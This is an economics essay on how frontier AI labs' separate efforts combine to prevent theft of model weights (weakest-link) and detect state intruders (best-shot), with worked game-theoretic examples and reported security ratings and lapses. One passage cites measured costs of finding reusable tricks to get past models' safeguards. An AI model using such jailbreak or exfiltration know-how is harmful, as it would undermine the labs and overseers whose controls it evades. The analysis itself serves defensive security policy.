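# Weakest-link theft prevention and best-shot intrusion detection among frontier AI labs

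## How separate security efforts combine into shared protection

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the most capable level. Each has its own data centres, staff and security budget, and a state attacker (an intelligence service or a group working for one) that wants a frontier model can try to break into any of them. The labs' safety as a group depends on how their separate efforts combine, and economists use different rules to describe this. Under the weakest-link rule, a group is only as protected as its least-protected member, while under the best-shot rule the single best effort protects everyone.

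Theft prevention seems to follow the weakest-link rule, because an attacker needs only one copy of one good model and can take it from whichever lab guards its model worst. Detection seems to follow the best-shot rule, because one lab that spots the attacker can warn the rest. If so, a government that wants to help should plan and fund prevention and detection separately.

### What a thief would take

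The target is a model's weights, which CBS News describes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* as the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what a model knows. While the weights stay on the lab's own servers, the lab can watch what customers do with the model, refuse some requests and ban accounts. It can do none of this to someone who has their own copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once its developer publishes the weights. The same applies if the weights are stolen.

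A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, named two further requirements. One is the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, which a thief might work out from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. By comparison, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. The lab cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can make as many more as it likes.

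Much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on people other than the lab. A thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that pushes a company to deploy its model safely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds the loss of possibly years of national technological advantage and a more intense race between countries afterwards. The lab might feel little of this because, as Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the public may never find out about a hack. In that case, users and national security suffer while the company faces no direct consequences.

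RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker they can probably stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most.

These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public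 commitment. The choice of rule matters because of such differences between labs, since the weakest and best efforts would be equal if every lab had the same defences.

### What the public knows about weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Around 1 October 2026, the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases were known. Her story was about letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of their defences against such attempts.

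The difference between "none" and "few" may depend on what counts as theft. RAND mentioned at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A leak gives outsiders the weights, as a break-in does, but it does not show that a state attacker has got through a lab's defences.

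Outsiders and insiders have taken or reached other material at AI labs. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes an outsider who took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. It also describes a former Google employee who was arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, and whom a jury convicted in January 2026. In July 2026, researchers from a security firm reached OpenAI's main code repository, which OpenAI says does not contain the weights. None of these cases was a theft of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have also complained many times of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights.

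I think most readers of Brundage's point would take little comfort from the absence of confirmed thefts, because the victim of a successful state theft may not notice it and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it, and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. Similarly, all the labs and everyone else benefit when no hostile state holds a stolen frontier model. The locks on each lab's servers help to produce that shared benefit, but they are not public goods themselves, since they guard that lab's property. Early knowledge that a particular attacker is at work can also be a shared good, provided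 that whoever has it passes it on.

Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to AI safety in general. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit, so companies acting in their own interest collectively supply too little safety. Brundage argues that a lab that tightens its security alone also slows its own research and product releases while its competitors carry on.

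Economists predict how much of a public good a group will supply by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each member, such that no member could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the group, and a group can have several.

### Three rules for combining effort

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns the efforts of n labs, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, into X, the level of the good that all of them receive. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three such rules and explains them with city walls. Under the total-effort rule, there is one wall, and its strength depends on the combined work of all its builders. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls, and only the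 highest matters.

The table applies each rule to three imaginary labs, A, B and C, with efforts of 2, 5 and 9.

| Rule | Formula | Level for everyone | Where one more unit of effort raises the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 | At any lab |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | Only at A |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 | Only at C |

The last column matters most for policy. Depending on the rule, the same unit of effort by the same lab can add a full unit to the whole group's protection or nothing. Varian says that many real systems are mixtures of these rules.

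Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" in a 1983 article in the journal *Public Choice*. Until then, economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant can build a dyke against the rising sea. He called this a "weakest link" case because the sea comes in at the lowest dyke, so any one islander can undermine everyone's safety, just as one weak link can break a chain. He used "best shot" for situations with a single prize of overwhelming importance, which any one member's effort might secure for the whole community.

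*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a later note, corrected a diagram in the original paper and described a family of intermediate rules. Each rule is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the result is total effort; if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others 0, it is weakest link. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the three labs in the table would get a level of 4.5. So a finding that strong labs contribute something to prevention would not by itself justify returning to the plain sum.

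Hirshleifer's main claim in 1983 was that free riding causes a smaller shortfall in the public good under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and a larger one under the best-shot rule. He used the weakest-link result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

A small invented example with three identical labs shows the reasoning behind the claim and its limits. Each lab's effort costs it 2 per unit. Each lab values the first unit of the shared level at 5, the second at 3, the third at 1 and the fourth at 0.

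Under total effort, the labs stop at a level of 2 because a third unit would cost the lab providing it 2 and bring that lab only 1. That unit would bring the three labs 3 in total, so the group would do better at a level of 3, and free riding leaves it one unit short.

Under weakest link, a lab that cuts its own effort lowers the level of protection for itself too, so it cannot rely on the others' effort. Each lab is willing to match the others up to a level of 2. This time 2 is also the best level for the group, so there is no longer a shortfall at that level. A third unit would need effort from all three labs, at a total cost of 6, for a joint benefit of 3. However, levels of 0 and 1 are also Nash equilibria, because no lab gains by raising its effort alone.

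Under best shot, one lab makes an effort of 2 and the others make none. The group would again prefer 3, so the shortfall is the same as under total effort. Varian also assumes that each unit of effort costs a given agent the same, and finds that the two rules lead to the same outcome. The second half of Hirshleifer's claim therefore needs a further assumption. It can hold if each unit of effort costs a lab more than the last and extra protection matters less as the level rises. Under total effort, several labs can then each do a little work at low cost, whereas under best shot one lab has to do the higher-cost work by itself. Even at constant cost there is some difficulty, since every lab would rather that another did the work.

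In the weakest-link example, the equilibrium of 2 units of prevention is best for the three labs, but it may not be best once people outside the labs are counted. Suppose a third unit would also spare outsiders a harm worth 4. Its joint benefit would then be 7 against a cost of 6, so the equilibrium would be too low. Varian's measure of social benefit also leaves outsiders out, because it adds up only the values of the agents who make the effort. The theft of model weights may harm outsiders much more than it harms the labs, so even if the labs free ride on one another only mildly, they may still do too little to prevent it.

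### From city walls to AI labs

The weakest-link half of this distinction resembles an existing argument about AI security. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses will simply try another, so the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a reusable trick for getting past each of four models' safeguards. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58. The testers found no such trick for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

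This is weakest-link reasoning, with figures for how large the gap between the weakest and the strongest can be. But it concerns customers who misuse a model through ordinary access. A lab could have excellent safeguards against misuse and poor defences against a spy who wants the weights, or the reverse.

Hirshleifer and Varian wrote about public goods and system reliability in general. The step from their theory to weight theft and the detection of state attackers is an inference, and it needs testing like any other. In symbols, let pᵢ be lab i's effort at preventing theft and dᵢ its effort at detecting intruders. The claim is that

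prevention = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

detection = max(d₁, …, dₙ)

The two efforts are separate, so the lab with the weakest theft prevention could in principle be the best at detecting intrusions. The minimum formula applies if the attacker values every lab's model about equally and can choose the easiest target. The maximum formula applies only if the lab that detects an intrusion tells the others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to do about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If it doesn't tell them, every other lab can detect only what its own dᵢ allows.

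## Why the least-protected lab can set the level of theft prevention

The minimum formula gives the protection that results from any set of efforts, but it doesn't predict which efforts the labs will choose. Varian addresses that with a small model in which each member of a group weighs its own gain from security against its own cost. He had programmers and system administrators in mind, but his reasoning also applies to labs if we assume that a theft at any one of them hurts them all.

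### Each lab's preferred effort

Let xᵢ be lab i's effort at preventing theft (the pᵢ of the minimum formula, renamed because P now stands for a probability). The lab gains vᵢ if no theft occurs at any lab, and each unit of effort costs it cᵢ. The probability that no theft occurs, P, depends only on the smallest effort in the group. Lab i's expected payoff is therefore

vᵢP(min(x₁, …, xₙ)) − cᵢxᵢ

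Varian assumes that P rises with effort, but by less and less.

Suppose that lab i is making the smallest effort, so that it alone controls the minimum. A little more effort raises P at the rate P′(x). That is worth vᵢP′(x) to the lab and costs it cᵢ, so the lab keeps going until the two are equal:

vᵢP′(x̄ᵢ) = cᵢ, or P′(x̄ᵢ) = cᵢ/vᵢ

The solution x̄ᵢ is the lab's preferred effort. Because P′ falls as effort rises, a lab with a higher benefit-cost ratio vᵢ/cᵢ prefers more effort.

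If the lowest effort among the other labs is below x̄ᵢ, any effort lab i makes beyond it costs money without raising the minimum. So lab i matches that lowest effort if it is at most x̄ᵢ, and otherwise stops at x̄ᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium, all the labs make the same effort, because a lab above the minimum could save money by coming down to it. This common effort cannot exceed any lab's preferred effort, x̄ᵢ, because that lab would cut back and lower the minimum. Every common effort from zero up to the smallest x̄ᵢ meets both conditions and is therefore an equilibrium. The lab with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the top of this range, which every lab prefers to anything below it. Varian derives this for two agents, and the same steps work for any number.

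Under the total-effort rule in his model, the agent with the *highest* benefit-cost ratio sets the level instead, and everyone else free-rides on its effort.

### Three labs with unequal stakes

For example, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. With no effort, theft is certain, and each additional unit of effort reduces the remaining chance of theft by about 63%. Suppose each unit of effort costs every lab 1. Then P′(x) = e^(−x), a lab's preferred effort is ln v, and the chance of no theft at that effort is 1 − 1/v.

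| Lab | Gain if no theft occurs (v) | Preferred effort | Chance of no theft at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | ln 20 ≈ 3.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 10 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the best equilibrium, all three labs make an effort of ln 2, and the chance of avoiding theft is 0.50. Lab A would be willing to make the effort needed for a 0.95 chance, but no amount of effort on its own defences can raise the group's chance that high.

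C has a good reason to stay at 0.69. If A and B are both already at 2.30 and C moves to 1, the chance of no theft rises from 0.50 to 0.63. That increase is worth 0.26 to C, but the move would cost it 0.31.

A planner maximizing the three labs' combined payoff would give each lab the same effort, since effort above the lowest lab's level achieves nothing, and would raise that effort until 32e^(−x) = 3. The solution is x = ln(32/3), or about 2.37, which makes the chance of no theft 0.906. The labs' combined payoff rises from 13.9 to 21.9, although C would be worse off.

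If the efforts of these same three labs simply added up, A would supply ln 20 and the others nothing, which gives a chance of 0.95, compared with 0.969 at the joint optimum. Free riding would therefore lower the group's chance by about 2 percentage points under total effort, whereas the shortfall under the weakest-link rule is about 41 points. Hirshleifer claimed that the weakest-link shortfall is the smaller one. This held in the earlier example of three identical labs but fails badly here.

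The optimum is also lower under the weakest-link rule, at 0.906 instead of 0.969, and Varian shows that this ordering holds generally. Raising the minimum takes effort from every lab, so each unit of protection requires three times as much effort from the group as it would under the total-effort rule, where a single lab could supply it.

### More labs, and labs that are alike

Varian models agents who value success equally but have different costs. In the weakest-link equilibrium, the highest cost in the group determines the level of reliability, whereas the average cost determines the optimal level. If new members come from the same population, the average cost stays roughly the same as the group grows, but the highest cost tends to rise. Varian concludes that systems become less and less reliable as members join, which suggests that theft prevention could weaken when another company reaches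 the frontier.

The three labs have different stakes but the same costs, though only the ratio of stake to cost affects the equilibrium. With A alone, the chance of no theft is 0.95. Adding B lowers it to 0.90, and adding C lowers it to 0.50. A fourth lab with a stake of 5 would leave it at 0.50, while one with a stake of 1.25 would lower it to 0.20. In this model, a new lab can lower the group's protection or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

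If the labs are identical, with v = 10 each, they all prefer an effort of ln 10, so no lab holds the others back, and the best equilibrium gives 0.90. The planner solves 30e^(−x) = 3 and also gets ln 10. Varian finds that with identical agents, the equilibrium and the optimum coincide whatever the size of the group. Each lab bears an equal share of the cost of raising the minimum and receives an equal share of the benefit, so the effort that is best for each lab is also best for the group.

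The loss in the first example therefore came almost entirely from the uneven distribution of stakes. The total stake was 32 in that example and is 30 in this one. If the original 32 were split evenly, the labs would reach 0.906 without any help.

The result for identical labs depends on P being a function of the smallest effort alone. If a thief tries each lab separately and the attempts succeed or fail independently, having more targets helps the thief even if they are equally well guarded. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, report a similar calculation by Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND. If a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks is only a little over a third. By the same arithmetic, three labs that each had a 0.90 chance of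 surviving a separate attempt would have only about a 73% chance of all surviving.

### Harm to people outside the labs

If a theft would also do 100 worth of damage to everyone else, the three identical labs would not change their behaviour, because this damage appears in none of their payoffs. The chance of no theft would stay at 0.90. A planner who counts the damage solves 130e^(−x) = 3, which gives an optimal effort of about 3.77 per lab. The chance of theft would then fall from 10% to 2.3%.

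An agreement among the labs would not close this gap. The extra effort would cost them 4.4 in total and be worth only 2.3 to them, so they would reject the agreement even if it could be made binding. Outsiders would gain 7.7 from the extra effort but have no say in the agreement.

| Labs' stakes | Outside harm | Best equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.906 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
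| 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.977 |
| 20, 10, 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.977 |

The figure of 100 is invented, but there are reasons to think that outside harm is large compared with what a lab itself would lose. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries but not for his main worry, which is that someone uses the model to do something terrible. A model capable of that remains capable of it after its developer releases a better one. This suggests that a lab's commercial stake in a particular set of weights may shrink with each new release while much of the danger to outsiders remains. Alper reported that Khanna's letters to the companies warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. This is a politician's warning, not an estimate, but harm on that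 scale would far exceed a lab's own losses.

A lab can deliberately reduce its own stake. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, extend Varian's games to any number of players and give each a second option called self-insurance. Protection makes a successful attack less likely, while self-insurance, such as a backup, reduces the player's own loss if an attack succeeds. In their payoff formula, a player who insures away half of its potential loss also halves what it gains from protection. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent might be a business that depends less on keeping any one model secret. If this reduced C's stake from 2 to 1, C's preferred effort would drop to zero, and every equilibrium with positive effort would disappear.

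### Agreeing on the best equilibrium

So far the labs have always reached the top of their range, but they may not. If all three of the unequal labs make an effort of 0.2, the chance of no theft is 0.18, and no lab can improve matters alone. No lab can improve matters alone if they all make no effort, either.

Varian considers the best equilibrium the natural one to expect because every agent prefers it. He also shows that two agents will reach it if they act in turn and the second can see what the first has done. The first agent knows that the second will match its effort, up to the second's own preferred level, so it has no reason to choose a lower effort. Experiments can test whether real people also reach the best equilibrium when they choose at the same time.

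Labs can see each other's products but not much of each other's security, which weakens the argument from taking turns. In *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) study contributors who have private information about their costs. An improvement in even one contributor's likely costs benefits them all, as one would expect when the most reluctant contributor sets the level. Non-binding talk can produce large gains, but it may be useless if the language is too crude. RAND's security levels are a crude language of this kind. A lab that hears a competitor claim SL3 learns roughly which attackers the competitor hopes to stop, but little about whether it would stop them.

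Barbieri and Malueg also report that when contributors are unsure of one another's costs, making them more alike can leave them worse off. Equal stakes remove the shortfall in Varian's model, where everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits, but they are not guaranteed to remove it in other settings.

Under the weakest-link rule, the group falls short because its members have unequal stakes (0.50 instead of 0.906), because they fail to coordinate (anything below 0.50), or because outsiders bear part of the harm (0.90 instead of 0.977). Ordinary free riding is not a cause, since a lab that cuts its effort below the others' loses protection itself. Better communication could move the labs out of a bad equilibrium, but it would not make C care more about theft. Varian turns to a legal standard of care for the shortfall that goodwill cannot fix.

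### How uneven the labs' security is

The size of the first problem depends on how much labs' defences against weight theft differ, and there appears to be no public, independent audit that compares them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit has outside experts grade nine AI companies, credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. It recommends an independent audit for Google DeepMind and auditing mechanisms for Meta's safety framework. Even Khanna, a senior member of Congress, had to write to the companies and ask. Outsiders at FAR.AI have tested misuse safeguards directly and found them to be "wildly uneven", but these are a different kind of security from defences against weight theft.

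The companies' own promises are the next best evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the security of model weights as an element in 11 companies' policies. This is some sign of a shared concern, but the promises vary in substance.

Google DeepMind is the most specific in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Its April 2026 framework recommends a RAND security level for each kind of dangerous capability: "SL2+" for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate such research. Of these, only SL4 corresponds to stopping most standard operations by leading state hackers. The framework adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND listed under each level,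 so a lab could meet "SL3" in this sense with defences quite different from those RAND had in mind.

Other companies offer less to compare. For xAI, the institute lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters. These address misuse and loss of control, but would not stop someone from copying the weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own. The lack of a framework matters less for models whose weights the developer has already released, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. A fair comparison of theft prevention would cover only models whose weights companies are trying to keep private.

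An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described a future standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. In the institute's judgement, the April 2026 version commits Anthropic to less than it recommends for the industry as a whole. The industry recommendation asks developers for a strong argument that neither use of their models nor theft of the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A company in a weakest-link group has a reason to promise less than it recommends for everyone, because high security is worth more to it if the others have it too. But a company that just found high security expensive would do the same, so the gap is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

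The institute also asked companies how fully they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai said it had no official framework. The other four companies did not return the survey. These answers cover whole safety frameworks, of which theft prevention is one part. Each company also assessed itself against its own framework, so one with modest commitments could truthfully report full implementation.

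Outside ratings of the companies vary widely, but they don't measure theft prevention either. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, the institute's seven reviewers gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1, with xAI at 0.65 and Mistral last at 0.33. The grades combine 37 indicators, ranging from whistleblower protection to military use. Access to models is covered mainly by one indicator, on how companies treat the risks they have identified. A company could therefore rank near the bottom of this index and still guard its weights well.

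Estimates by AI security specialists bear more directly on theft. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that some labs were still much lower. She stressed that none of this was public and that the estimate was her own. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. That single figure doesn't show how much companies differ, which matters under the weakest-link rule, and the essay's details suggest that security varies even within one company.

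Anthropic is the main example. The essay describes controls there that go some way towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how much data can leave the network. It also describes several lapses in spring 2026. A badly configured publishing system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, though nothing in the essay suggests that the group copied the model's weights. Anthropic had the best overall grade in the institute's index, but it also had the most conspicuous security failures that spring.

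A lab's own level of protection depends partly on the weakest of its many entry points. Grossklags and colleagues give the examples of a weak password or one infected computer, from which an attacker can spread through an organisation. Thiergart mentioned that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Insiders are another entry point. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The allegation is unproven and concerns what people said in meetings, but a lab with excellent network security could be just as exposed to this kind of recording as any other lab.

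Thiergart saw some labs moving towards SL4 while others remained far behind. If her estimate is even roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with Varian's model. In his equilibria, strong labs reduce their effort to match the weakest lab's, so A, B and C should be equally badly defended. The most likely explanation is that a lab's security also protects things it would not lose in a theft from another lab, such as its own trade secrets and its customers' trust.

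Grossklags and colleagues model the extreme case as a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the least-protected player and everyone else escapes unharmed. Players then have good reason to protect themselves slightly better than the least-protected player, and for almost all settings of the game they spend more on protection than would be best for the group. Real labs are probably somewhere between the two games. A's extra spending is worth a good deal to A because it keeps A's model from being stolen, but it does much less for the public if the thief would be equally happy with C's.

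## When the least-protected lab does not set the level

The minimum formula fits an attacker like the sea in Hirshleifer's example, which comes in wherever the dyke is lowest. A state attacker can instead compare the value of each lab's model weights with the difficulty of stealing them, and it may pass over a badly guarded model that it does not much want.

### The attacker's choice

Let aᵢ be the value of lab i's weights to the attacker, sᵢ the chance that an attempt to steal them succeeds, and kᵢ the cost of the attempt. The attacker picks the lab with the highest value of

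aᵢsᵢ − kᵢ

and attacks nobody if this is negative for every lab. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, uses almost the same condition to study terrorism, with a single cost K for all targets. K includes the retaliation and loss of foreign aid that an attacker can expect, as well as the value of attacking someone else instead.

Suppose an attempt costs the same at each of three labs. As before, A has the best defences and C the worst.

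| Lab | Value of weights | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected gain if C's weights are worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 0.2 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 48 |

If C's weights are worth 20, the attacker goes for B, although C is three times as easy to steal from. Even if C halved the attacker's chance of success there, the attacker would still go for B. If C's weights are worth 80, the attacker goes for C, as the minimum rule predicts.

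The switch happens when C's weights are worth 30, a third of the value of B's. If the attacker's chance at C were only 0.25, C's weights would have to be worth 72. So when the labs' defences are similar, the minimum rule holds only if the models are near substitutes for the attacker. When one lab is much easier to rob than the others, it can be the target even if its model is clearly inferior. In both versions of the example, the group's exposure depends on one lab, the most attractive target, which need not be the least protected.

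Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose language models. That would make the leading labs' models near substitutes for many purposes. He added that some companies had bigger leads in very specific areas. An attacker who wants a model for one of those areas has fewer labs to choose from.

When B improves its defences, the attacker may switch to another lab. If B halves the attacker's chance of success to 0.1, the attacker's expected gain there falls to 9, and C becomes the target at 12 (with C's weights again worth 20). This switch can increase the expected harm to everyone else. Suppose a theft from B would do harm of 90 and a theft from C harm of 60, because C's model is nearly as dangerous even though this attacker has little use for it. B's improvement would then raise the expected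 harm from 18 to 36. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), who worked out the formal version of the terrorism model, find that a defender sometimes prefers to leave one place more vulnerable even when protecting it better would cost nothing.

Better protection can also stop an attack. If each attempt costs the attacker 15, B only needs to lower the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.16. The attacker's expected gain from attacking B is then 14.4, less than the cost of an attempt, and no lab is worth attacking. Brundage similarly wants stealing a model's weights to cost much more than recreating the model.

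In Bier's model, separate defenders spend more than a single defender would, because each benefits when an attack moves to someone else. This resembles the "weakest target" game of Grossklags and colleagues. But Bier's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. For AI labs, that harm could justify the extra spending if the spending deters an attack, but not if it only moves the attack to an equally dangerous AI model.

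### Effort above the minimum

Bier assumes that the attacker can see everyone's defences, while the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. The labs could be in the same position. If C's weights are equally likely to be worth 20 or 80 to the attacker, the attacker's gain averages 33. Halving the attacker's chance of success at C would lower that average to 21, and halving it at B would lower the average to 30. Improving C's defences helps much more, but improving B's now helps too.

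Economists call a public good "weaker-link" when the smallest effort matters most but greater efforts still add something. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of protection against computer viruses among the users of a network. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers this case and the three earlier rules:

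X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are fixed weights, and ρ determines how well one lab's effort can replace another's. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula because the ease of replacement does not depend on how much effort the labs are making. If ρ and every β are 1, the result is the sum of the efforts. The result approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards infinity. Values of ρ below 1 describe weaker-link goods, and values above 1 describe "better-shot" goods, for which the largest effort matters most.

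The next table applies the formula to efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Each β is one third to keep the results on the same scale, so setting ρ to 1 gives the average instead of the sum.

| ρ | Shared level | Gain if the lab at 2 adds a unit | Gain if the lab at 5 adds a unit | Gain if the lab at 9 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ (minimum) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (weaker-link) | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
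| 1 (average) | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Towards ∞ (maximum) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, a unit of effort at the weakest lab raises the shared level about six times as much as one at the middle lab. For any negative ρ, the shared level is zero if even one lab makes no effort.

When strong labs' extra effort adds to protection, free riding returns. Arce and Sandler describe a game in which two players can each contribute up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version, a single unit from one player gives each player a benefit of 3, and a unit from the other raises this only to 4. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are those in which one contributes a unit and the other nothing, for net gains of 1 and 3. Both would be better off if each contributed two units, for a net gain of 4 each, but either could then do better by cutting back to one.

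Even a slight departure from the minimum rule can matter. Cornes and Hartley consider identical players who divide their income between private spending and the public good. For three players who each have an income of 12 and care equally about the two uses, their formulas give a best equilibrium of 6 under the exact minimum rule. Under the softened rule, the equilibrium approaches 3 as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the rule approaches the minimum. This happens because a player who contributes one unit less than the others lowers the shared level by a full unit under the exact rule, while a small cut from equal contributions lowers it by only about a third as much under the softened rule, which makes cutting back more tempting. The result gets worse as the group grows. Varian's finding that identical agents can reach the best outcome for the group therefore depends on the minimum rule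 holding exactly.

No one appears to have estimated ρ for the theft of model weights. With equal β's and ρ below 1, the CES formula gives the most influence to the lowest effort, so it cannot describe an attacker who ignores C because C's model is not worth stealing.

### Layers of defence inside one lab

Some security specialists reject weakest-link reasoning altogether. Hoepman argues in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that a well-designed system does not fail when one part fails. A hacker who gets through a company's firewall, for example, still faces network monitoring and the antivirus software on each computer.

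Suppose a thief has a 0.5 chance of getting past a lab's firewall, a 0.2 chance of escaping its monitoring and a 0.1 chance of defeating its controls on copying weights. If these chances are independent, the thief has a 0.01 chance of getting past all three layers, which is a tenth of the chance of getting past the strongest layer alone.

A's layers do not protect the group, because an attacker who fails at A can still try to steal C's weights. Hoepman's point concerns defences that an attacker must beat one after another. Layers help determine each lab's sᵢ, and the attacker then compares labs.

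A lab also has more than one way in. An engineer who works at the lab may face only the controls on copying, and would then have a 0.1 chance of success instead of 0.01. The layers may not be independent either, since one stolen administrator account could defeat several of them. A lab's protection therefore depends on the combined layers along its easiest route.

Hoepman also treats logging as a line of defence, but it is less help in protecting weights. The operator of an electronic-purse system can spot a cloned card from its transactions and blacklist its number, so the thief can use it only briefly. A lab cannot blacklist a stolen copy of its weights, so it has to detect the theft before the copying is finished. The size of the files helps because, as Brundage points out, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes and a lab can limit the speed of traffic leaving its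 data centre. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy.

### Free alternatives to a stolen model

An attacker has little reason to steal a model if it can download one that is nearly as good. A free model worth f reduces the value of a theft from aᵢ to aᵢ − f, or to zero if the free model is better.

In the version of the example where the three labs' weights are worth 100, 90 and 80, suppose someone publishes a model worth 85. C's weights now add nothing to what the attacker can get for free. B's add 5 and A's add 15, so the expected gains are 1 from B and 1.5 from A. The attacker's best expected gain has fallen from 48 to 1.5, so a small cost would deter it. If it attacks anyway, it will target A, the best-protected lab, because only A's weights are much better than the free model.

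Open weights can therefore make theft less likely and make the minimum rule fail without making the public safer. If the main worry is what a hostile group could do with a model worth 85, publishing the weights has already given that group the model.

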